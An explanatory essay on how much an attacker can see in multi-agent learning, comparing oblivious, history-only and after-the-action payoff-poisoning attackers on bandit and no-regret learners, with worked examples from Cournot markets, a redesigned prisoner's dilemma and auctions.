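# Attackers who see every player's actions: how realistic the assumption is in multi-agent learning

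## What an attacker can see in a repeated game

Multi-agent learning is the study of programs that learn while acting alongside other learning programs, such as automated bidders in an ad auction or pricing tools on a marketplace. Each program tries something, gets a result that depends partly on what the others tried, and adjusts. Researchers have studied what happens when somebody tampers with those results. Much of this work assumes the attacker has a "full view", meaning that the attacker sees what every program did in the current round before choosing what to change. A full view contains several things, and how realistic the assumption is depends on what they are.

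### The game

Suppose three firms sell the same product through one online marketplace. Every week each firm decides how much to offer. The price falls as the total offered rises, so each firm's revenue depends on all three outputs. The marketplace pays each firm for what it sold, and the firm subtracts its own costs to get one number, its profit. The next week it chooses again, leaning towards outputs that have been profitable. Economists call this Cournot competition. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case, with 10, 50 and 100 simulated firms.

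In general terms, the firms are players, a week is a round, an output is an action, and the list of all three outputs is the joint action. In round $t$, player $i$ picks an action $a_i^t$, the joint action is $a^t$, and player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i(a^t)$. The player doesn't know the function $u_i$. It learns the payoff of the action it took, but not the payoffs other actions would have given. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021), each player likewise receives its own loss and sees neither the actions nor the losses of the others. Many papers on attacks have only one learner, which chooses among several "arms" with fixed average payoffs, and the multi-player papers take most of their vocabulary from this setting.

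Regret measures how well a player has learned. It is the gap between what the player earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds, holding the other players' moves fixed:

$$R_i = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)$$

Here $a_{-i}^t$ stands for the actions of everyone except player $i$. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round, $R_i/T$, goes to zero as the game gets longer. Its total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. For EXP3.P, a standard bandit algorithm, total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Leaving out constants, that is about 100 units over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million.

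Holding the other players' moves fixed is somewhat unrealistic. If the first firm had offered 40 crates every week, the other two would have seen different profits and gradually moved to different offers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own definition. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) argues more generally that the usual benchmark is suitable only for environments that don't react to the learner. Low regret in a game is therefore a weaker result than it sounds.

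A Nash equilibrium is a joint action (or a mix of actions for each player) from which no player gains by changing its own part alone. For the three firms, it is the set of outputs at which none of them would want to make a crate more or less, given the other two. No-regret learners approximate a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, as Ma and colleagues recount, but in general they only approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser pattern of joint play that no player could improve on by committing in advance to one fixed action. Cournot competition is an easier case, with a single Nash equilibrium, and Yao and colleagues list several algorithms that bring the players' actual choices to it on bandit feedback alone. An attack on such learners succeeds if it makes the firms settle on different outputs.

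Payoff poisoning means changing the payoff a player observes so that it learns the wrong thing. Researchers also call it "reward poisoning" or "utility poisoning". The player sees $u_i(a^t) + c_i^t$ instead of $u_i(a^t)$. In Yao and colleagues' attack, only the observation changes. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the players actually receive the altered loss, and for games about money they suggest altering it through taxes or subsidies. A marketplace could similarly misreport a firm's revenue or charge it a real fee. The firm's learning algorithm can't tell the difference, though someone checking the firm's accounts might.

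The attacker's budget is the total size of its changes over all rounds. A sublinear budget is one whose average per round goes to zero, as average regret does for a no-regret learner, so the tampering looks negligible in a long enough game. But budgets can be counted in two ways. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), the budget of an attacker who sees the action first includes only changes to the actions the learner took. The budget of an attacker who commits beforehand includes, for each round, the largest change it prepared for any action, so equal budgets needn't do equal harm.

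### Five things inside "the attacker sees everything"

The assumption that an attacker sees every player's actions combines several separate questions, namely when the attacker sees, which players it sees, what it sees of them, what it knew before play began, and what it can change. An attacker can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another.

The simplest difference between attackers is scope, meaning which players' actions they can see. The marketplace deals with all three firms, while a supplier to one of them may know only that firm's output. An attacker can also observe more players than it tampers with. The attacker in Yao and colleagues' work alters a single player's payoff, but calculates the size of each change from all the players' actions.

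Observations also differ in content. Seeing a firm might mean seeing its output, its profit, the probabilities from which it drew that output, or only some aggregate. The weekly price is an aggregate because it depends on the sum of the three outputs and doesn't reveal how much each firm made. Game theorists have long studied such partial observation as imperfect monitoring. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes classical stochastic games in which each player observes the public state and its own action, but gets only a random signal of the opponent's action.

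Prior knowledge is easy to overlook, because a log of everyone's actions doesn't supply it. The marketplace could record every crate and every sale and still not know what it costs a firm to make a crate, in which case it doesn't have that firm's payoff function. Papers differ a lot in what they grant here:

- The designer in Ma and colleagues knows the whole payoff table for all players, and also how fast their regret grows, but needn't know which algorithms they run.
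- Yao and colleagues require complete knowledge of one player's payoff function, the victim's. They list this as a limitation and hope that a later attacker could learn the function by watching play.
- *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives its attacker the true parameters of the problem and even the random noise in each payoff.
- In *Learning to Attack* (2026) the attacker has to train a stand-in for the victim's decision rule, and an attack can fail because the stand-in is wrong.

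That last attacker also interferes differently, since it alters the information the learner sees before choosing but not the payoffs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) restricts the attacker further, letting it control only its own move. The victim learns by changing its action slightly at random and checking whether its costs rose or fell. A rival that receives a noisy signal of each change can coordinate its own move with it, and the victim then attributes to its own change an effect that was partly the rival's. In the market, suppose that one firm tries a slightly larger output and a second firm, having received such a signal, raises its own output at the same moment. The second firm has falsified nothing, but the price falls further than it otherwise would, and the first firm concludes that expanding is a worse idea than it is.

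### One round, three attackers

Timing is the distinction that the theory treats most carefully, and it is clearest when one writes out a single round.

An oblivious attacker makes all its decisions before play.

1. Before the first week, the attacker writes a schedule of changes for every week to come.
2. In week $t$ the three firms choose their outputs, and the market turns these into true payoffs.
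3. The attacker adds the changes it scheduled for week $t$, whatever has happened in the meantime.
4. Each firm sees its altered payoff and updates.

This is barely an attacker, since *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives random measurement error caused by the surroundings as its example.

A history-only attacker reacts to past rounds but must commit before the current actions exist.

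1. Each firm settles the probabilities with which it will choose among its possible outputs this week.
2. The attacker consults its record of earlier weeks and commits to a change for every output that each firm might choose.
3. The firms draw their outputs, and the market turns these into true payoffs.
4. Each firm sees its payoff plus the change that the attacker had attached to the output it chose, and updates.

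The order comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which studies a single learner. In that paper's model, the attacker also sees every arm's true reward for the current round before committing. This doesn't carry over to a game. With three firms, the rewards depend on outputs that nobody has chosen yet.

An after-the-action attacker waits.

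1. The firms choose their outputs, and the market turns these into true payoffs.
2. The attacker reads the outputs and the payoffs.
3. The attacker chooses a change for each firm it can reach.
4. Each firm sees only the altered payoff and updates.

Wang and colleagues describe this sequence for a single learner. The attacker has full observation if it sees every player's action at the second step.

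In an intermediate case, the attacker knows the history, the learner's policy and its current probabilities, but not the action drawn. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025) assume this attacker in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, and the attacker of Lykouris and colleagues also knows the probabilities. Not knowing the drawn action protects the player only if the player randomises. A deterministic algorithm chooses its next action from what it has observed, so an attacker who has that record and knows the algorithm can work out the action in advance. Lykouris and colleagues make this criticism of earlier algorithms. If a firm follows a fixed rule, an attacker who sees only the history but has good prior knowledge is in nearly the same position as one who sees the action before attacking.

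*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) also narrows the gap between attackers who see the action and those who commit beforehand. An attacker who sees the action before choosing a change could instead decide in advance what change to make for each possible action, then apply the one that matches the action played. The learner's experience would be identical, but the corruption is measured by the change actually made if the attacker waits, and by the largest change on its list if it commits.

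The designer in Ma and colleagues prepares a complete payoff table before each round, as an attacker who sees only past rounds would. But its cost depends only on the cell where the players land, so it belongs with the attackers who act after seeing the players' actions. Somebody also still has to look up the joint action to hand out the payoffs from the right cell.

### The names are unreliable

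Papers use the labels "strong", "weak", "attack" and "corruption" inconsistently for these attackers. Wang and colleagues use "corruption" for the history-only attacker and "attack" for the one who waits. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, use "strong corruption" for the one who waits. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) calls its history-only attacker adaptive. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, cite one 2019 paper by Fang Liu and Ness Shroff as an example of the strong model in one place and of the weak model in another.

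| Work | Oblivious | History-only | After-the-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | weak | medium, "corruption" | strong, "attack" |
| Di and Gu | | weak corruption | strong corruption |
| Xu and colleagues | | weak attack | strong attack |
| *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* | | adaptive | |
| Yao and colleagues | | | "strong" corruption |
| *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* | | | "attack/corruption" |

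A "weak" attacker may be one who never reacts to anything or one who reacts to everything except the current action. Liu and colleagues instead use "strong" and "weak" for the two ways of counting the budget. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018) uses another scale, on which a "prescient" attacker may know all the data, including future rounds. That describes someone who tampers with a finished dataset, but not an attacker in a game still in progress. Checking where in the protocol the attacker commits is safer than relying on the adjective.

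### What "realistic" might mean

People who call full observation realistic, or unrealistic, may be making any of three claims.

One assumption is that some attacker can see every player's actions. Xu and colleagues call it more realistic to model an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's action, because a malicious user of a recommendation system sees the recommendation before sending false feedback. That seems right about timing, and it also seems to fit the leading example in Lykouris and colleagues, a bot that searches until a certain ad comes up and then doesn't click on it, even though their formal attacker has to commit before seeing the action. But both examples support only the timing, because the user and the bot each see only what the system showed them, which is a small part of the joint action in a market of many learners. The attacker's ability to tamper also needs a separate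 argument. Yao and colleagues consider one poisoned player very realistic but say it is unclear whether anyone could poison many.

The claim that somebody with this access would attack needs separate evidence. The marketplace that serves the three firms plainly sees all their outputs, but we can't infer its motives from that. Ma and colleagues stress that their mathematics is the same whether a benevolent designer steers players towards an outcome that is better for all of them or a malicious one steers them towards its own gain, so evidence about motive has to come from outside the model.

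The remaining claim is that the conclusions hold even if the attacker has weaker access, so it hardly matters whether anyone has the full view. How plausible this is depends on whether the result concerns a defence or an attack. Xu and colleagues' second reason for studying the after-the-action attacker is that a defence against it can serve as a building block for defences against weaker attackers. A proof that an attack succeeds doesn't transfer in this way. If the attacker computes its changes from the joint action, somebody has to show separately that the weekly price alone is enough.

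## The view that the operator is the attacker

In most of the systems this research is meant for, the operator sees every player's actions. On one view, the operator is the attacker, and the assumption of full observation just describes how marketplaces and ad exchanges work. Defenders of this view have to show that the operator sees the joint action, can change the payoffs, and might want to change them.

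### Access, means and motive

The operator already has access to every player's actions, because it computes the payoffs and each payoff depends on the joint action. A marketplace can't pay three firms without knowing what each delivered, and an ad exchange can't pick a winner without reading the bids. The operator also has this information early enough to attack, because it knows what everyone did before any player learns its payoff.

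The operator also already sends each firm the number the firm learns from, so it doesn't need to break into anything. An outsider would have to get into the firm's systems or the marketplace's.

Motive is harder to establish, since a marketplace that ruins its sellers will lose them, but an ordinary commission can be enough to create a conflict of interest. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) uses a market with two firms as a running example. The price is 1 minus the total output, and each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 1/6 of a unit, the price is 2/3, and each firm's profit is 1/36. Suppose, as an addition to their example, that a marketplace takes a percentage of the firms' revenue. Total revenue at the equilibrium is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, but it would reach its maximum of 1/4 if the firms made 1/2 between them. The marketplace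 would then collect an eighth more in commission, but the price would fall to 1/2, the cost of making a unit, so the firms would earn no profit even before paying the commission.

A commission doesn't always have this effect. Ma and colleagues simulate two farmers who share a pasture, where every extra sheep lowers the price of all the others. At the equilibrium, the farmers graze 12 sheep each and take in about 58.8 in total, but they would take in about 63.2 if they grazed 10 each. The farmers have no costs in this game, so an operator on commission would want the same thing as they do. Whether the operator has a motive depends on what it is paid for, so a claim about "platforms" in general is too broad.

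The operator fits the role of the attacker well, but the papers on attacks mostly describe other attackers. The malicious designer in Ma and colleagues' example is a mafia boss who wants two prisoners to keep quiet. *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, a doctoral thesis by their coauthor Young Wu (2024), imagines third parties who disrupt traffic or misinform investors about the economy. Yao and colleagues describe an adversary who targets a single "vulnerable or insider agent". Kolumbus and Nisan come closest to the platform argument, noting that the platform often supplies the software that bids for an advertiser and that this software may serve the auctioneer instead.

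### Redesigning the game

Ma and colleagues' game redesign attack suits an operator best. They write payoffs as losses, so lower numbers are better. The designer isn't a player. It wants the players to choose one target joint action nearly always, and the target needn't be an equilibrium of the original game. Before each round it commits to a table of new losses, and only the change to the losses for the joint action the players choose counts against it.

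Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this can be cheap. Each prisoner either stays silent or informs on the other.

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Original losses | Redesigned losses |
|---|---|---|
| silent, silent | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| silent, informs | 5, 1 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| informs, silent | 1, 5 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| informs, informs | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In the original game, each prisoner does better by informing, losing 1 rather than 2 if the other stays silent and 4 rather than 5 if the other informs, so both inform and lose 4 each. In the redesigned game, each does better by staying silent, losing 2 rather than 2.5 if the other stays silent and 1.5 rather than 4 if the other informs. The designer has changed only the two cells in which exactly one prisoner informs. Each time the prisoners land in one of those cells, the designer has to change their losses by a total of 5 (3.5 for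 the silent prisoner and 1.5 for the informer). But the prisoners learn from the new losses to avoid those cells, and they settle on both staying silent, where the designer changes nothing.

Ma and colleagues simulated this with both prisoners running EXP3.P and averaged the results over five runs. The totals in the last column are the cost per round multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Both silent | Cost per round | Total cost, roughly |
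|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 7,100 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.09 | 90,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 99% | 0.03 | 300,000 |

When the game gets a thousand times longer, the total cost rises by a factor of about 42. The prisoners lose 2 each instead of 4. The attack achieves the designer's goal and leaves the victims better off, so we can't tell whether an attack harms the players from whether it reaches its target.

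The general recipe is a formula. Let $a^\dagger$ be the target, $M$ the number of players, and $d(a)$ the number of players who choose their part of the target in joint action $a$. Player $i$'s new loss is

$$\ell_i(a) = \begin{cases} \ell_i^o(a^\dagger) - \left(1 - \frac{d(a)}{M}\right)\rho & \text{if } i \text{ plays its part of the target} \\ \ell_i^o(a^\dagger) + \frac{d(a)}{M}\,\rho & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

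where $\ell_i^o$ is the original loss and $\rho$ is a margin that keeps the new losses within the game's normal range. With $\rho = 1$ and two players, this gives the 1.5 and 2.5 in the table. It would also give 2 where both inform, but the designer leaves the original 4 in place because that discourages informing even more.

At the target everyone plays their part, so the new loss equals the old one. Anywhere else, a player who leaves its part of the target loses $(1 - 1/M)\rho$ more than it would have by staying, whatever the others do. Each such round therefore adds that amount to the player's regret. Since the player is a no-regret learner, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and so must the number of rounds it spends away from the target:

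$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rounds off target}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{M}{(M-1)\rho}\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The designer incurs a cost only in those rounds, and at most a fixed amount in each. Its total cost therefore grows no faster than the players' regret, so the better the players learn, the lower the bound on the cost. For EXP3.P, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

This works only if the target's original losses lie strictly inside the normal range. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the designer wants the first player always to choose rock and the second always paper. The first player then loses every round, which is already the worst possible result, so the designer can't make the alternatives look worse. Ma and colleagues instead make the target look better than it is at first, then let its loss drift back to the true value. The drift has to be slow enough for the target's small remaining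 advantage to add up faster than the players' regret. The guaranteed bound on total cost is therefore higher, growing as $T^{3/4}$ against EXP3.P. In one set of simulations, the players were at the target in 34% of rounds after 10,000 rounds and 88% after ten million.

Although the designer fixes the table before play, somebody needs the joint action to apply it, since a silent prisoner is assigned 2 or 1.5 depending on what the other one did. In this game, a player's true loss identifies the joint action, because each of the values 1, 2, 4 and 5 appears in only one cell for each player. Writing out the table in advance also soon becomes impractical as players are added. Two farmers with 16 options each need 256 cells, and ten would need about 1.1 trillion. A real designer would wait for the joint action and compute one cell, as an operator does anyway when it calculates payoffs.

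### What an outsider with money can't do

The idea of steering a game by changing its payoffs is older than the work on learning programs. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) consider an interested party who wants to influence a game it doesn't control. The party can only promise the players money, with a separate promise for each joint action. It can't make new rules, forbid any strategy or charge the players. The paper assumes only that players never use a strategy when another does at least as well in every case and better in some. The $k$ is the amount the party actually has to pay once the players behave as it wants. *Game Implementation* (2022) states the same problem as choosing payment promises so that no player wants to play an undesired strategy.

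Monderer and Tennenholtz emphasise that offers need not be paid out when the players follow the desired behaviour. A party that everyone trusts to pay can promise a large sum for a situation that the promise itself prevents. Wu makes the link explicit by describing the basic redesign as a "0-implementation", because it leaves the target's payoff unchanged. The designer still has to pay, mostly in the early rounds, because the players don't know the game and have to try other actions to discover the target.

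Wu also notes that k-implementation only ever adds to payoffs, while game redesign can add or subtract. This difference affects who the attacker could be. Suppose an outsider with money but no control over the game wants the two prisoners to stay silent. A prisoner who informs on a silent partner loses only 1, and promises of money can't increase that loss. The outsider therefore has to reduce the loss from mutual silence from 2 to 1 or less, which costs at least 1 per prisoner in every round. The designer in Ma and colleagues' example avoids this payment by raising the informer's loss from 1 to 2.5. Only someone with an operator's power to fine players or misreport their results could do that.

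Yao and colleagues describe a similar divide in 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues on steering no-regret players with incentives. Incentives whose total grows sublinearly with the number of rounds are enough to steer the players to an equilibrium the game already has, but holding them anywhere else by that method requires a total proportional to the number of rounds. I think this is the best technical argument for treating the operator as the attacker.

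### When the platform also supplies the learner

A log of everyone's actions doesn't include the players' costs or how much they value a sale, but a platform can collect this information through software it supplies to them. Kolumbus and Nisan describe an advertiser who enters its key parameters into a website, whose agent then bids on the advertiser's behalf in a long series of auctions. If the platform owns the website, the advertiser has told the platform how much it values an ad.

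They study what happens when users give their agents false parameters. In the market with two firms, a firm whose true unit cost is 1/2 does best against an honest rival by telling its agent that the cost is 3/8. The agent then produces too much, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. If both firms reason this way, they declare 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

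A platform that supplied both agents could use the same method for its own benefit. Kolumbus and Nisan's formula implies that agents set to assume a unit cost of 1/4 will settle on an output of 1/4 each. At that output, sales revenue, and hence a percentage commission, is highest and the firms' profits are zero. The platform would only have to change that one setting, and could still report every price and payment accurately.

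Kolumbus and Nisan expect competition to limit this, since another company could offer advertisers an agent that serves them better. That seems plausible where advertisers can tell that their agent is underperforming. An advertiser with no profit would surely notice, but one whose agent is slightly too aggressive might blame the market. The case also fits the theory of payoff poisoning imperfectly, because an operator that controls the learner could choose its actions directly instead of misleading it.

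### Why lie, when the operator can change the rules?

An operator can openly raise its fees, set a minimum price or change the auction rules. It seems odd that it would falsify payoffs instead, and odder still that it would keep the total change to them small.

Research on sellers who face learning buyers strengthens this objection. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg study a seller who repeatedly offers an item to one buyer, whose value for it varies from round to round. The buyer uses a "mean-based" algorithm, which rarely picks an action whose past payoffs are clearly lower than another's. EXP3, a close relative of EXP3.P, is mean-based. They prove that the seller can collect nearly everything the items are worth to the buyer.

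In a simplified case, the item is always worth 1 to the buyer. The seller gives it away for the first half of the game and charges 2 for the second half. Buying earns the learner 1 per round in the first half and loses it 1 per round in the second, but the running total for buying stays above zero until the very end, so the algorithm keeps buying. A person would have stopped buying at half-time. The seller collects an average of 1 per round, the item's full value. The buyer gains nothing, and has no regret either, because never buying would also have earned it nothing. With a fixed, known value the seller could have done as well by charging 1 throughout, but the same kind of trick still works when the value varies and the seller can't see it. The seller never has to lie. Braverman and colleagues also construct a learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better than post the best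 fixed price, so the weakness depends on the type of learner.

*Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) explains why an auctioneer might lie. The auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break its own rules as long as no single bidder can detect it. For each bidder, there must be some set of bids by the others that would have produced what that bidder sees under the rules. An auction is credible if the auctioneer has nothing to gain from such deviations.

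The sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, fails this test. If the bids are 10 and 6, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the other bid was 9.90, and the winner can't rule that out.

The gain comes from secrecy. Suppose two bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In an honest second-price auction they bid their values, and the seller receives 1/3 on average. If the seller openly switches to making the winner pay its own bid, the bidders respond by bidding half their values, and the seller still receives 1/3. If it announces the second-price rule but lies about the second bid, the bidders still bid their values, and the seller collects almost the full value of the higher bidder. That value averages 2/3, so the lie nearly doubles the seller's revenue.

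This answer works better for people than for learning algorithms. A no-regret learner responds to the payoffs it receives, whatever the stated rules are. If those are the payoffs of a pay-your-bid auction, it will gradually learn to bid as if it were in one. Against the algorithm, a secret change therefore has no lasting advantage over an open one. Secrecy instead protects the operator's standing with the people around the algorithm, such as the advertiser who decides whether to stay and the regulator who may ask questions. This gives an operator a reason to hide its tampering, but it is not evidence that any operator has done so.

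Akbarpour and Li's results also bear directly on full observation. They cover auctions that maximise revenue when only winners pay and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. Among those in which everyone bids once, only the first-price auction is credible. The winner pays its own bid, so a lie about the other bids has no effect on the price. Among those in which honest bidding is always a bidder's best strategy, only the ascending auction is credible. The auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone, so inventing a rival bid risks losing the sale. In the second-price auction the auctioneer sees every bid, including the winner's, so it knows exactly how far an invented bid can raise the price without losing the sale.

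### Small budgets and undetected lies

Papers on payoff poisoning usually address detection through the attacker's budget. Yao and colleagues call a sublinear budget "imperceptible", and Wu gives avoiding detection as one reason for an attacker to keep its changes small. The auction examples show that the size of the changes doesn't always determine whether players can detect them. The auctioneer who turns a 6 into a 9.90 can do something similar in every auction without any winner catching it, even though the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In a first-price auction, by contrast, a winner who bid 10 and gets a bill for 10.01 knows at once, even though the change is only one cent.

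The range of the reported payoffs can also reveal an attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu and Lai study games in which the players' actions also move the system from one state to another. They show that an attacker who can set rewards without limit always has an efficient attack, but warn that rewards outside the original range are easy to detect. They also prove that changing rewards alone has limited power if the rewards stay within that range.

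Ma and colleagues keep their losses within the range and, in one variant, use only values that the original game could produce. In rock-paper-scissors, this designer reports a win or a loss at random, with the odds set to produce the required average. Over ten million rounds, the attack holds the players at the target 88% of the time, the same as the version with fractional losses. Each report looks normal, but the absence of ties across many rounds does not. The two players' results also needn't be consistent, so the designer may tell both that they won the same round. Neither would notice alone, but they would find out if they compared results. Akbarpour and Li's condition has the same gap, since it covers only what a single bidder can detect.

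"Sublinear" also describes long-run behavior, and the early rounds can look very different. In the sheep game, the designer's changes averaged 9.4 per round over the first 10,000 rounds, while the farmers' combined sales at the target were only about 63. An ad exchange could run 10,000 auctions quickly, but a market that clears once a week would take 192 years to reach that many rounds.

A small budget does help against one kind of check, in which an auditor knows what a player should have earned on average and compares this with its actual total. If payoffs vary randomly and independently, the total will be off by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ even without tampering, which is about 1,000 units over a million rounds, leaving out constants. The auditor can't distinguish tampering that grows more slowly than this from random variation. The basic redesign, at about $\sqrt{T}$, is borderline.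 The rock-paper-scissors version, at $T^{3/4}$, could reach about 32,000, and the bound for Yao and colleagues' attack on the fastest learners they consider, $T^{5/6}$, is 100,000. If most of those changes push the payoffs in the same direction, the auditor should detect them easily, even though both budgets are sublinear.

However, the auditor would need to know the original payoff function and every player's action in each round. Often only the operator has a complete record of those actions.

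## The view that full observation is a worst case worth assuming

The designer of a learning algorithm rarely knows who will try to mislead it. On this view, the designer should assume an attacker who sees every player's actions, because an algorithm that withstands that attacker will also withstand those who see less. It then doesn't matter whether any real attacker sees that much.

### Imitating a weaker attacker

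The argument is that an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's action can imitate one who sees only the history. For each action $a$, it works out the change $c_t(a)$ that the history-only attacker would have committed to. It then waits for the learner to choose $a_t$ and applies $c_t(a_t)$. The learner sees the same payoffs either way, so it has the same regret. In a game, the imitator may need to see the joint action to know which change to apply.

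The imitator also has to be able to afford this, given that its budget counts only the changes it makes and a history-only attacker's counts the largest change on each list. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, compare the two totals in one line:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t(a_t)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |c_t(a)| = C'$$

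Suppose the history-only attacker's list lowers the first action's payoff by 0.3 and the second's by 0.1, and the learner takes the second. The history-only attacker uses 0.3 of its budget, while its imitator uses 0.1. The imitator never uses more, so a regret bound that holds against every after-the-action attacker with a budget of 100 also holds against every history-only attacker with the same budget. That bound may not be the best available, because an algorithm built for history-only attackers can sometimes do better against them.

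The attacker in Lykouris and colleagues also knows what reward every arm would have given this round. An imitator who sees only the chosen arm's reward has to simulate the others by drawing them from the right distributions, which requires knowing those distributions. Defence papers often assume the attacker knows them.

The difference between the two counts can be very large. In Ma and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the designer spent about 90,000 over a million rounds to keep both prisoners silent. But in every round, even when both stayed silent, its table contained a change of 5 for the cells in which exactly one prisoner informs. If the largest change in the table counted, the designer would have spent 5 million. Its spending grows sublinearly with the number of rounds by the first count and linearly by the second.

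The after-the-action attacker can also choose when to attack. Many bandit algorithms divide each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it, to make up for how rarely some actions are tried. A payoff from an action with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by 100. Di and Gu point out that an attacker who sees the action can wait until such an action comes up and then use its budget on that round. A history-only attacker has to prepare the change in every round, and in 99 rounds out of 100 it uses up budget with no effect.

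### How authors justify the choice

Xu and colleagues argue that their attacker is realistic with the example of a malicious user who reads a recommendation before sending false feedback. The attacker in their mathematics is much better informed than that user, since it knows the learner's algorithm, everything about the environment and every action the learner takes. A defence that works against this attacker also works against the user, because the attacker can imitate the user.

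Their other reason is that such a defence helps to build defences against weaker attackers. They cite *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) for this, which is an odd choice because the attacker there decides from the history alone, and the method turns an algorithm that needs the attacker's budget as an input into one that doesn't. The imitation argument proves the claim anyway.

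Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022) state the view most plainly in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*: "We do not make any assumption on the attacker." Their attacker may know the algorithm, the true parameters, the random noise and the chosen arm. The only assumptions are about what the attacker can do: it has a total budget, and the payoffs it reports must stay between 0 and 1.

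Xu and colleagues' own algorithm is a defence that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. If an arm's rewards have averaged 0.5 over 100 tries and the attacker's total budget is 20, the average without tampering can't have been above 0.7, even if the attacker used the whole budget to lower this arm's rewards. The algorithm therefore adds about 0.2 to its estimate, so that tampering alone can't make it reject a good arm. After 1,000 tries, the addition has shrunk to 0.02. The size of the budget is the only fact about the attacker that the calculation uses, so it gives the same result whatever the attacker saw and whenever it looked.

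### Two precedents from cryptography

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. In the modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. An army can replace a leaked key in an afternoon but needs years to replace the whole system.

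The action that a randomised learning algorithm draws each round is something like a key, because nobody can work it out in advance from the algorithm and the history. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports assuming an attacker who knows the algorithm and the full history but not the current action, like the one in Liu and colleagues' work on policy gradients. Full observation is a stronger assumption, because the attacker also sees the current action.

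The "rushing" adversary is a closer precedent. In many cryptographic protocols, the parties are supposed to send their messages simultaneously in each round. A rushing adversary controls some of the parties and reads the honest parties' messages for the round before sending its own. Cryptographers assume this because real networks don't deliver every message at the same instant, so a dishonest party can delay its own.

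Suppose two people want to toss a coin by telephone. Each names 0 or 1, and the result is heads if the numbers match. Whoever speaks second decides the result. The usual remedy is for both to send their numbers in a sealed form that they can't change later, then open them once both have arrived. An attacker who acts after seeing the players' actions has the same advantage as the person who speaks second, but the remedy is harder to apply because a firm can't seal its output from the marketplace, where it is needed to calculate the payoff.

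### Defences carry over and attacks don't

A defence result covers every attacker with certain powers, so it still holds if the real attacker has fewer. An attack result shows that one attacker with those powers succeeds, so the attack may not work if the real attacker lacks one of them.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack of this kind, in which the attacker watches which arm the learner pulls. Whenever it isn't the target, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that arm look worse than the target. A good learner soon stops pulling the other arms, so the attacker rarely has to act. The learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 14 for a million rounds, leaving out constants. Lykouris and colleagues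 had published a robust algorithm a year earlier, but it assumed an attacker who commits before the learner chooses. Liu and Shroff write that this difference "leads to opposite results".

| Work | Result | Attacker | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shroff | attack | after-the-action | not to attackers who can't see the choice in time |
| Lykouris and colleagues | defence | history-only | not to attackers who wait |
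| Di and Gu | defence | after-the-action | yes, to history-only attackers |

The multi-agent attacks of Ma and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues belong in the same category as Liu and Shroff's. They show a danger wherever someone can set payoffs based on the joint action.

Most of the defences, including those of Xu and colleagues and He and colleagues, also assume that the payoffs before tampering follow a fixed rule. This restriction matters in games, because an action's payoff shifts whenever the other players change what they do. Di and Gu's defence allows the payoffs before tampering to change every round in response to the history, so it can protect one player among many, even if the attacker sees what all the others did.

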